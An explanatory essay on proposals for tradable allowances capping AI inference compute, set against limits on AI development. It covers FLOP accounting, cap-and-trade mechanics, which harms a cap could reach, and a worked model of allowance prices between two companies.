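# Tradable allowances on AI inference as an alternative to limits on AI development

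## Inference, training and the idea of a tradable allowance

Tradable allowances on AI inference are a proposed form of regulation in which a government would limit the total computing that companies may use to run AI models, divide that total into allowances, and let companies buy and sell them. A company that wanted to run its models more would have to buy allowances from another company willing to run its own less. The better-known alternative is to limit AI development, so that companies build new and more capable models more slowly or not at all. No country has a scheme of tradable inference allowances. The idea combines a way of accounting for the computing that AI uses with a market instrument that economists devised for pollution in the 1960s.

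### Training, inference and research

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. *Training* is the computation that sets or changes the parameters. The developer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the fragment that came next, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. Further rounds of training then refine the model with feedback on its answers. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce outputs, without changing its parameters. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, while inference takes a little computing for each request.

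Developers use much of their computing power ("compute") for work other than training the models they release or answering customers. They run experiments to see which ideas work, generate artificial data, and train models that they never release. *R&D compute* includes all of this work as well as final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final training runs for its released models. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure dollars rather than computing operations. Still, a law that restricted only final training runs would not cover most of what these companies spent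 on making better models.

Inference can be divided by who receives the output. *External inference* is what a developer sells or gives to people outside the company, such as a chatbot's replies. *Internal inference* is what the developer runs for itself, including AI agents that write its code and do its research. Both may use the same chips, model and arithmetic. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a rise in compute used for internal inference, relative to external inference, could be a sign that AI is taking over more of a company's research. Companies probably already track their compute closely for budgeting and planning, but sorting it into categories is harder.

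Internal inference can also feed training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference at deployment, where a model uses compute to answer a user's request, from inference during training, where a developer has a model work at length on a task and then trains a model on the results. OpenAI reportedly built o3 partly in this way, using many runs of the earlier o1 to generate training data. Such runs are technically inference, but they serve R&D. A cap on external inference alone would not restrict them, which matters a great deal if the aim is to slow the development of more capable models.

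All these activities compete for the same chips. So does safety research, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats as separate from serving customers and advancing the frontier. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. A cap on external inference would therefore have covered about half of OpenAI's compute that year.

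### FLOP, FLOP/s and chip-hours

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the rate of computation, just as litres per minute measures the rate at which water flows.

Models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Hence the rule of thumb in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025): inference takes about 2*N* FLOP per token, where *N* is the number of parameters. Take a model with 500 billion parameters and an exchange of 750 tokens, question and answer together:

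2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 750 = 7.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

That is 750 trillion operations for about a page of text. The rule is approximate because it leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, and this computation grows with the square of the text's length. The rule also overstates the number of operations in "mixture-of-experts" models if *N* includes every parameter, because these models use only some of their parameters for each token. Mixtral-8×7B, for example, activates two of its eight "experts" at a time.

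Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on a coding model, counts 2 FLOP per parameter for computing the output and about 4 more for working backwards to find how each parameter should change, which makes 6. Suppose the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model trained it on 10 trillion tokens (an invented figure). The run would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as 40 billion exchanges like the one above. A service with a billion users who each had one such exchange a day would use that much in forty days.

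A *chip-hour* is one hour of one AI chip. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in units of a reference chip, usually Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak speed by the H100's, normally for low-precision 8-bit arithmetic, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

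Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic as 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, the 750-token exchange would occupy one chip for 0.38 seconds, but real workloads fall well short of the peak. Denain and Wu convert FLOP to chip-hours by dividing by the peak speed, by the fraction of the peak that the chip actually achieves, and by 3,600 seconds. If the chip achieves a tenth of its peak, the exchange takes 3.8 seconds, or about a thousandth of a chip-hour. FLOP measure work done and chip-hours measure equipment occupied, so a company that uses its equipment less efficiently needs more chip-hours for the same number of FLOP.

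### Cap and trade in five steps

The market half of the scheme goes back to the Canadian economist John Dales's book *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968). Dales proposed that a government decide how much waste a body of water may receive, issue rights to discharge that amount, and let polluters trade them. In 1972 the economist David Montgomery proved in the *Journal of Economic Theory* that, under idealised competitive conditions, such a market meets the target at the lowest total cost.

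The European Union launched its carbon market on this pattern in 2005. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* recounts that regulators at first gave out too many permits and the price crashed; they later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have now fallen by roughly 47%. Other climate policies also reduced emissions, so the market did not cause the whole fall.

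For inference, the cycle would have five steps, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and one *allowance* is the right to run 10²¹ FLOP of inference, which covers about 1.3 million of the exchanges described above.

1. The regulator sets the *inference cap*, the legal limit on what covered companies may run in the period: 10 million allowances for the year, or 10²⁸ FLOP.
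2. The regulator issues the allowances, free or by auction. A gets 6 million and B gets 4 million.
3. The companies trade. A finds that it can serve its customers with 5 million and sells the spare million to B, whose business is growing.
4. At the end of the year each company reports the inference it ran, and auditors check the reports. Both A and B ran 5 million allowances' worth.
5. Each company *surrenders* allowances to match its report, which means that it hands them to the regulator, who cancels them. A company that comes up short pays a penalty.

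Total inference comes to 10 million allowances' worth, whatever trade A and B make. Under fixed quotas for each company, A's spare million would have gone unused while B turned customers away. Many schemes also permit *banking*, which would have let A keep its spare allowances for a later year instead of selling them.

### Why regulators look to compute

The public is concerned with what AI does, and a FLOP count is at best an indirect measure of that. The case for counting compute anyway is that everything else is much harder to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, when governments were already restricting chip exports and subsidising chip production. AI needs data, algorithms and compute. People can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects that a supplier can refuse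 to provide. Running AI at scale often takes thousands of chips, in large data centres that draw a lot of power and are therefore hard to hide. Outsiders can measure and verify the quantity of computing. A small number of firms also dominate the key steps of making the chips, from design through lithography machines to fabrication, so a government has to deal with only a few firms.

Most of these points hold for inference as well as for training. Sastry and colleagues wrote that compute policy could alter the distribution of AI deployment and the overall pace of AI progress. They also saw limits to such policy, because some specialised models are dangerous but need little compute, and they advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone. Christoph notes that cloud providers already track usage by the processor-hour because they bill for it.

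The comparison with carbon is imperfect because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, while the harm from compute depends on how it is used. The same 7.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP can produce a soup recipe or a fraudulent email. Christoph acknowledges this ("Compute is not harm") and would combine permits with safety evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular applications.

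### What the proposals would ration

The proposals differ first in what they would limit. Bornstein and Bedi's *We Need AI Efficiency Incentives for Accessibility and Sustainability* (January 2026, revised in May and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML) proposes rationing inference to make AI more efficient. Christoph, writing for the World Economic Forum in February 2026, would use tradable permits to ration the compute for high-stakes training runs. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a plan called Plan A, which would ration hardware. Participating countries would cap their stocks of AI chips and robots, and permits would become the expensive constraint on having more, according to passages quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, would limit how fast any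 single AI system may run, as Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* explains.

Aguirre's limit is a hard ceiling with no trading. It starts at 10²⁰ FLOP/s and is paired with a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP on all the computing that goes into a model's output, including training. The purpose is to prevent runaway superintelligence, meaning AI whose abilities quickly grow beyond human control. Aguirre defines the rate in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* as the compute that goes into the next output divided by the time between outputs. For a single network working steadily, that is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. Enforcement would rely partly on the chips. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 500 H100s at peak speed, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Aguirre expects the ceilings to become harder to maintain as hardware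 gets cheaper, and thinks better algorithms may require lowering them or make them less relevant.

Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is the output of about 50,000 H100 chips at peak speed. Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was 1.74 million H100-equivalents, enough to run more than thirty separate systems at that limit. A limit on each system's speed therefore doesn't limit total computation, because a company could keep adding systems as long as it could find chips for them. An inference cap fixes the total but lets any one system run as fast as its owner's chips and allowances permit.

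None of these proposals is law, and existing rules that refer to compute use it differently. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the regimes that set compute thresholds and finds that all of them base the threshold on training compute and none attaches an obligation to inference. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts additional requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would include the invented model above, trained with 3 × 10²⁵. These requirements do not restrict how much compute the developer may use, then or later. Other rules do cover the use of AI, but mostly its use by people outside the company that runs it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined American and European rules as they stood in 2025 and found gaps that could let systems a company uses only internally escape the intended oversight.

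## Which harms a limit on use can reach

Only one of the proposals for rationing compute would cap inference, and it deliberately leaves development uncapped. In *AI Cap-and-Trade* (January version), Bornstein and Bedi (2026) fear that a cap on development compute would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental" to leading research. They think a cap on inference would still bring much of the benefit. Companies such as OpenAI earn their money from inference, so allowances would have value, and a small, efficient company could get part of its income from selling its surplus. Inference also accounts for an outsized share of AI's emissions, according to the studies they cite.

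Bornstein and Bedi give no separate evidence for their fear that limiting development would hold back innovation, and the studies they cite on regulation and economic growth would count against their own scheme too. Their favourite example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, suggests that limits can encourage innovation. American export rules left DeepSeek short of advanced chips, so it designed models that need less computation. On Bornstein and Bedi's account, it matched the leading models at a fraction of the cost of training and running them. The export rules restrict chips for research just as much as chips for serving customers, so if scarcity pushed DeepSeek into better research, a mild cap on development might do the same for others. Bornstein and Bedi want incentives much less severe than the export rules, but that is a reason to set a cap loosely, not to exempt development from one.

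### Where the compute and the electricity go

They are right about revenue. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and spent $2.4 billion on computing for paying customers.

Its total compute bill, however, was $8.95 billion. Free users accounted for at most another $640 million, so external inference came to no more than 34% of the bill. The rest went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. A year earlier, external inference could have been as much as 49%. As the previous section noted, OpenAI's compute was split about evenly in 2025, but the company plans to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, with nearly $440 billion of that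 going to training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. A cap on external inference would therefore cover between a third and a half of the compute at these two companies, and the share seems to be falling.

This looks hard to square with the common claim that inference uses far more compute than training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, puts the difference at up to several orders of magnitude for widely used systems. The claim is about a single model and its own training run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, writes the compute that one model uses over its lifetime as

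C ≈ ND + C_post + dNI

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens in the training data, *C_post* the compute for later rounds of training, *d* the number of requests and *I* the number of tokens per answer. (The formula leaves out constants.) With a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, inference overtakes the first round of training after 10 billion requests. OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day, on the figure that Bornstein and Bedi use, so that would take four days, or twelve if one allows for training's threefold cost per token.

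But the formula omits experiments and unreleased models. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. That is nearly four times what Denain and Wu's estimate implies for its final training runs, but only a little over a third of their estimate for all its R&D compute. So a company can spend far more on inference than on training any one model while still using most of its compute for development.

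The emissions premise needs more qualification. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest presumably runs finished models for uses such as cloud services and advertising. Inference may well use most of AI's electricity, then, even though it is the smaller part of Anthropic's bill.

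Data centres' electricity use and emissions are modest in global terms. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects about 950 in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. It also projects that their emissions will reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, 2% of the power sector's total. Those figures include training and ordinary computing, so even a perfect cap on external inference could remove only part of the 2%.

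Everyday chat makes up only a small part of the computing load from AI use. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily prompts use 850,000 kilowatt-hours, an average draw of about 35 megawatts. OpenAI had 1,900 megawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even if only half of that capacity served customers and some of those chips sat idle, 35 megawatts would be a small part of the load. Heavier jobs probably account for much of the rest. The IEA reports that video generation, long reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

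### Harms that grow with use

A cap misses half or two-thirds of a developer's compute, and how much this matters depends on the harm. Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, divides AI into four layers: chips and data centres, R&D, training runs, and deployment. Calero argues that a limit should act at the layer where the risk arises. Misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) and catastrophic misuse come mostly from more capable models, so Calero would limit R&D compute to address them. Job losses depend on how intensively businesses deploy capable systems, so Calero would address them by limiting deployment.

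Calero's second rule is that a hard cap suits a harm that jumps past some point, while a tax suits one that rises smoothly, because a tax lets the most valuable uses continue. Most harms at the deployment layer rise smoothly, which weakens the case for an inference cap. Making allowances tradable helps, because users with valuable purposes can outbid the others, much as they would keep paying a tax. Calero still doubts that cap-and-trade suits AI, mainly because equal amounts of computation do different amounts of harm.

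A limit on use is best suited to electricity consumption, because every operation uses power, whoever asks for it. According to the IEA, the energy needed per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, yet the electricity used by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, so efficiency alone has not held the total down. A fixed cap on operations would hold it down for the companies and activities it covers, and better chips would then reduce it further. But an operation run on hydropower would use up as much of an allowance as one run on coal. Bornstein and Bedi make the same complaint about a proposed tax on data centres' electricity, and their own scheme needs an adjustment factor to reward clean energy, which a carbon price would do without one.

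A cap also limits how many AI agents can work for customers at once, and so how much human work they can take over. An agent that runs on the 500-billion-parameter model from the previous section and writes 50 tokens a second through a working year of 2,000 hours would produce 360 million tokens and use 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a third of an allowance. Under the invented cap of 10²⁸ FLOP a year, companies that spent every allowance on such agents could run about 28 million of them in office hours, or about 6 million round the clock. Real agents also reread documents and their own notes, which would lower these numbers. For comparison, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

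A fixed cap permits more agents as models become more efficient. If next year's model does the same work with half the parameters, the same cap permits 56 million agents in office hours. A cap based on the chips' rated speed would permit more agents over time even if models did not get smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of rated capacity could run about 1.8 times as many agents. Bornstein and Bedi want efficiency, so for them this is a success. Someone who wants to protect jobs would have to keep lowering the cap to keep the number of agents from growing.

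Trading also does little for the workers most at risk. Suppose a firm pays $50,000 a year for a job that an agent could do for $10,000. Allowances would have to add more than $40,000 to the cost of the agent before the firm preferred the employee. A much lower allowance price would already drive out idle chat, homework help and many of the tools that make employees more productive. Calero makes a similar objection to a flat tax on tokens, which hits AI that assists workers as well as AI that replaces them, and proposes a tax that rises with the capability of the model. Calero assumes that more capable systems tend more towards replacing people, but admits this may be wrong. A uniform cap can slow displacement only if it is very tight, and most of the early cost would fall on harmless uses.

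A cap would do even less to curb bulk misuse, such as mass fraud and propaganda. A million personalised fraudulent emails, at one 750-token exchange each, would use about three-quarters of an allowance. The computing would cost about $2,000, assuming a thousandth of a chip-hour per exchange and roughly $2 an hour for an H100, which is close to what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid for equivalent computing in 2024. If scarcity raised the price tenfold, the campaign would cost $20,000, which a fraudster could recover by taking $1,000 from each of twenty victims among the million recipients. The cap would hurt spammers who make a fraction of a cent per message, but more lucrative crime could remain profitable. Calero notes that the highest bidders are sometimes also the most dangerous, an exception to the case for letting them continue.

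### Harms that grow with capability

Some of the worst harms require very little inference, or inference that the cap doesn't cover. Consider people who want a model's help to build a biological weapon. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and there are *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that people make 1,000 independent attempts to use a model for a mass killing, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 9.5%. If a cap prevented a fifth of the attempts, that chance would fall to 7.7%. If instead a stronger model raised each attempt's chance of success to one in 1,000, the overall chance would rise to 63%. A cap would probably prevent fewer than a fifth of the attempts, because someone planning a mass killing is unlikely to give up over a few dollars'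 worth of allowances. Refusals and screening by the company that runs the model could lower each attempt's chance of success, and so could a decision not to build or release the model.

Someone who stole a dangerous model would run it without allowances. Ord points out that a stolen model is worth less if it needs a lot of computing to perform well, since the thief must then find the chips. This protection comes from the cost of the hardware and would exist without a cap.

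Loss of control could begin inside the developer, before any customer has used the model, and the cap does not cover internal inference. Fewer agents outside the company would mean fewer chances for one to go badly wrong, but the danger depends much more on what the agents can do. Dangerous abilities might also appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps appear because tests score nearly right answers as wrong, but with a dangerous ability, full success is often what matters. If such an ability appeared suddenly in a new model, a limit on the number of its users would come too late to prevent the first accident.

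### Capability bought with inference

The line between use and capability is less clean than this suggests, because a model can often solve harder problems if it computes for longer before it answers. Ord offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A law based only on training compute would not account for capability gained through extra inference. Each tenfold increase in inference is worth about as much as 0.7 orders of magnitude more training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference therefore gains 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude, which puts it roughly level with a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. About 27 times the usual inference would bring it level with a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

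The 0.7 figure is rough. It draws on work from 2021 and 2023, the earlier part of which concerned board games, and Ord warns against relying on it too heavily. Extra computing helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and many methods reach a point where more of it stops helping. Developers were already raising that point when Ord wrote. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. This suggests that heavy use is no longer rare, though it doesn't show how much capability each unit of inference adds.

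There is therefore a good argument for governing inference as well as training, but it is weaker as an argument for a cap on *total* inference. Suppose someone uses 100,000 times the usual computing on one important question. The 750-token exchange takes 7.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so this would take 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a tenth of one allowance. The cap would still let anyone who could afford it do this. Aguirre's ceiling on the speed of each system is closer to the right kind of rule, though it too would need to be low enough to have an effect.

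A total cap does limit how many people can do this at once. In Ord's formula, inference compute is *dNI*. If the cap fixes that product and the model stays the same size, using a hundred times as much computing on each request leaves room for only a hundredth as many requests. Companies would have to choose between many quick answers and a few very good ones.

When developers use inference to train a better model, as OpenAI reportedly did for o3, customers get the benefit without paying for the computing again. The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, a system for playing the board game Go that DeepMind described in 2017. It used a neural network to suggest good moves, then searched thousands of possible continuations to find better ones. DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated the cycle. After 4.9 million games,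 the system had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best humans. The network reached 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional.

Ord thought a similar loop might work for language models but was unsure how far it would go. Where it works, a cap on external inference would cover only the final answers, which take little compute.

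### The race to build stronger models

The main objection to capping use is that companies could still race to build more powerful models, and might even give their researchers the chips that customers can no longer use. By Calero's rule, a limit on use acts at the wrong layer for dangers that come from capability.

Defenders of a cap can reply that use pays for development, as it now does at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, partners' fees and marketing. That comes to about $10.7 billion, compared with at least $5.9 billion spent on computing for training, research and internal use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter.

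OpenAI, by contrast, could not have funded its research from sales in 2025. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that revenue of $13.1 billion exceeded the direct cost of earning it by only $5.6 billion, while R&D cost $19.2 billion. Investors covered much of the gap, and OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in new investment. Those investors presumably expect future customers to repay them, so a cap that looked permanent would deter some of them. Calero accepts that lower revenue would slow research but calls the effect indirect, which seems right. A regulator could not know in advance whether a given cut in inference would delay the next model by a week or a year.

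The other reply, which is the stronger of the two for jobs, is that slower spread gives society time to adapt. Ord suggests that if AI systems need a lot of inference to match human workers, the first ones to do so may cost more than the workers. Researchers could then study these systems, and political leaders could see them at work, before businesses adopted them widely. The price of allowances would lengthen that period. A cap on use could also prolong the stage when AI is just starting to displace workers. Calero thinks preparation for mass unemployment may be most effective then, when people can see the problem and political support for measures such as unemployment compensation is strongest.

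A limit on use would also reduce people's experience of AI, which is part of how they adapt to it. Calero argues against a ban on new data centres partly because the spread of weaker AI brings economic benefits and lets institutions find out what they are unprepared for. Ord worries that if developers keep their most powerful models internal, the public and policymakers won't be able to try them, so regulation will be slower and the shock greater when the models are released. A cap on external inference that leaves research unrestricted could widen the gap between what developers have and what the public has seen. If models improve quickly inside developers during the cap, workers and governments may spend the extra years adapting to systems that are already out of date.

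## How trading sets a price and divides the cap

An inference cap would affect companies mainly through the price of an allowance, whatever the government's aim. Bornstein and Bedi give a small mathematical model of how a company would respond to that price. The model explains why a company would run less inference if it had to hold allowances, but it needs one more equation to explain where the price comes from.

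### How one company responds to a price

Let *x* be the amount of inference that a company runs in a year. Bornstein and Bedi assume that more computation improves performance with diminishing returns, and write the remaining shortfall, or "loss", as x^(−k), where *k* is a positive number. If *k* = 1, going from one unit of inference to two cuts the loss from 1 to 0.5, while going from nine units to ten cuts it by only about 0.011. Each unit also costs an amount *a* in electricity, cooling and equipment. The model counts loss and money in the same unit, so the company chooses *x* to maximise

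−x^(−k) − ax

One more unit reduces the loss by about kx^(−k−1) and costs *a*. The company stops where the two are equal:

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Now suppose that the company receives allowances for *F* units and can buy or sell allowances at a price *b*. If it sells *y* of them (a negative *y* means that it buys), it maximises

−x^(−k) − ax + by, with x + y no greater than F

An allowance left in a drawer earns nothing, so the company sells whatever it doesn't use, and *y* = *F* − *x*. Running another unit now costs *a* plus the *b* that the company could have had for the allowance. The price simply joins the running cost:

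x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is less than before whenever *b* is above zero, and Bornstein and Bedi conclude that companies in their scheme provably use less computation.

The allocation *F* doesn't appear in the answer, so it doesn't affect how much inference the company runs. It only affects how many allowances the company buys or sells, and so how rich it is. (This doesn't hold if a company can earn more allowances by computing more, as it could under Bornstein and Bedi's own allocation formula.) But if *F* doesn't affect use, the proof shows nothing about the cap. The result depends on *b*, whose value Bornstein and Bedi assume. Their charts set it at 0.01 in some cases and at the square root of *a* in another.

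In one of the charts, a company has allowances for ten units. With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.01, it would use exactly ten units without a cap. At a price of 0.01, it uses 7.07 and sells 2.93. Its loss and running costs, less the money from the sale, fall from 0.200 to 0.183. Bornstein and Bedi present gains like this as evidence that the scheme can leave companies better off. But the gain depends on somebody buying the 2.93 units. If every company were like this one, all would try to sell, the price would fall to zero, and each would go back to using ten units.

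### The price at which use equals the cap

What the model lacks is the requirement that the companies' total use equal the cap, *C*. Adding up over all companies, each with its own running cost aᵢ, we get

Σ (k/(aᵢ + b))^(1/(k+1)) = C

The left side falls as *b* rises, so at most one positive price satisfies the equation. If the companies would use less than *C* even when allowances cost nothing, the price is zero and the cap has no effect.

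Take two companies, Ash and Birch, both with *k* = 1. Ash's running cost is 0.01 a unit and Birch's is 0.04, so without a cap Ash uses 10 units and Birch uses 5. The government sets a cap of 10 and gives each company five allowances. (Two real companies would haggle, and one might have the power to push the price around. Ash and Birch stand for many companies of each kind.)

If the government bans trading, Ash has to halve its use while Birch carries on as before. One more unit would then be worth 1/25 − 0.01 = 0.03 to Ash, after running costs. Birch's last unit is worth 1/25 − 0.04 = 0 to Birch. If trading is legal, Birch will part with a little of its allocation for almost nothing, and Ash will pay up to 0.03 a unit for it. As allowances change hands, Ash's need becomes less pressing and Birch's more so, until the two values meet at the price that solves

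1/√(0.01 + b) + 1/√(0.04 + b) = 10

The solution is a price of about 0.019 per allowance. Ash uses 5.88 units, Birch uses 4.12, and Birch sells 0.88 allowances for a total of about 0.017. The costs in the table are each company's loss plus its running costs, after any payment for allowances.

| | No cap | Cap, trading banned | Cap with trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's use | 10 | 5 | 5.88 |
| Birch's use | 5 | 5 | 4.12 |
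| Ash's cost | 0.2000 | 0.2500 | 0.2455 |
| Birch's cost | 0.4000 | 0.4000 | 0.3909 |
| Combined cost | 0.6000 | 0.6500 | 0.6364 |

Trading recovers a little over a quarter of what the cap costs the two companies. Birch ends up better off than it was without a cap, but at Ash's expense. Together they are necessarily worse off, because payments between them cancel out and the cap only removes options. The cap therefore has no net benefit in this model, and the case for it has to rest on harms that the model omits.

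If the government gave all ten allowances to Ash instead, the price would still be 0.019, and Ash and Birch would still use 5.88 and 4.12 units, respectively. But Birch would have to pay Ash about 0.078 for its allowances.

The price is quite sensitive to the cap. It would be about 0.008 with a cap of 12 and about 0.040 with a cap of 8, and tightening the cap from 10 to 8 more than doubles it. A regulator could limit such swings with a price floor or ceiling. The price also depends on the cost of computing. If better chips cut both companies' running costs by 0.005, the allowance price would rise by the same amount and neither company would run any more inference, so the saving would go to whoever held the allowances.

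In the example, the seller is Birch, whose computing costs more. Ash's computing costs less, so it wants to do more of it and has to buy allowances. This also complicates Bornstein and Bedi's hope that efficient companies would earn money by selling their surplus. A company does become a seller if it needs less computation for a given result, which Bornstein and Bedi represent with a higher *k*. At the same price, a company with Ash's running cost and *k* = 2 would use 4.1 units and have 0.9 to spare. Bornstein and Bedi also measure allowances in power, so a company with power-efficient chips would get more operations out of each allowance and could become a seller too. But a startup that overpays for its chips might also sell allowances, because it can't afford to use them.

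### What the gain from trading is worth

Combined cost is lowest when one more unit of inference is worth the same to both companies. Suppose it is worth 0.03 to Ash and 0.01 to Birch. Moving a small amount from Birch to Ash then gains about 0.02 a unit, and further moves keep adding value until the two values are equal. Trading makes them equal because each company buys or sells until another allowance is worth exactly the market price to it. Ygge and Akkermans (2011) set out the general result in *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*. The market maximises the sum of traders' utilities if they take the price as given and their utility is quasi-linear, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same to them however many they have.

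A regulator who knew both companies' costs could assign them 5.88 and 4.12 units. With a market, the regulator doesn't need to know those costs. Ygge and Akkermans tested a similar idea on a simulated building where 100 offices shared a supply of cold air. Each office in their market used only its own data, yet the market controlled the temperature as well as a central controller did with data from the whole building. But the central controller did much better than an earlier market that other researchers had designed, so trading doesn't guarantee a good result.

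Even a perfect market would maximise only the value that traders are willing to pay for, which can differ a good deal from value to society. An investment fund might pay a dollar for an answer that lets it buy shares a moment before a rival fund, even though most of its gain is the rival's loss. The fund would get the inference ahead of a student who has only one cent to spend on an explanation of fractions.

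The student's problem is partly a lack of money. Adding up everyone's willingness to pay treats a dollar as equally important to a rich advertiser and a poor clinic. AI companies may bid with investors' money, so a loss-making company such as OpenAI could outbid a small profitable one for allowances. The bids also leave out the harm an answer does to other people.

### How companies ration their customers

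Whether allowances end up with the users who value them most also depends on what companies do with them. According to the consultancy BCG, AI providers until recently charged many business customers a flat subscription and handled surges in demand by limiting requests, making people wait or slowing the service. In 2026 many of them began to charge for use. In April, Anthropic started moving its business customers to a fee of $20 per user plus a charge for each token, citing a shortage of compute. OpenAI began charging by the token for Codex, its coding agent, the same month. Other companies kept flat prices and tightened their limits. BCG expects that prices will next start to rise and fall with demand, as wholesale electricity prices do.

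A weekly limit has the same defect as a cap without trading. Someone with an urgent job must stop at the same point as someone who is playing around, and neither can sell what they don't use. If Ash bought allowances from Birch and then gave all its customers equal limits, inference would move to the company that valued it more, but not to the customers who valued it more. Charging by the token would pass the price of allowances on to each user, but it would also bring back the problem of the student with one cent. For that reason, a government might reasonably prefer to ration some inference equally.

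In the market for chips, buyers reserve more than they need because they are afraid of running short later and have few ways of selling the excess. BCG reports that only 1% of data centre space is vacant and that customers commit to about 92% of new capacity before it is built. Yet some of the chip clusters that businesses rent or own are only 5% utilised. Tradable allowances would give companies a reason to sell allowances they didn't need, although a company that expected prices to rise might hold on to them anyway.

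### Auctions of computer time at Harvard and Google

Organisations have sometimes auctioned computer time among their own members, using money they issued themselves. In 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described such an auction at Harvard for time on the PDP-1, a shared computer. Ygge and Akkermans recount that users received different amounts of money depending on the importance of their projects, and that they learned how to bid over time. The price rose and fell with demand. The auction also avoided the periodic swings in use common under monthly budgets.

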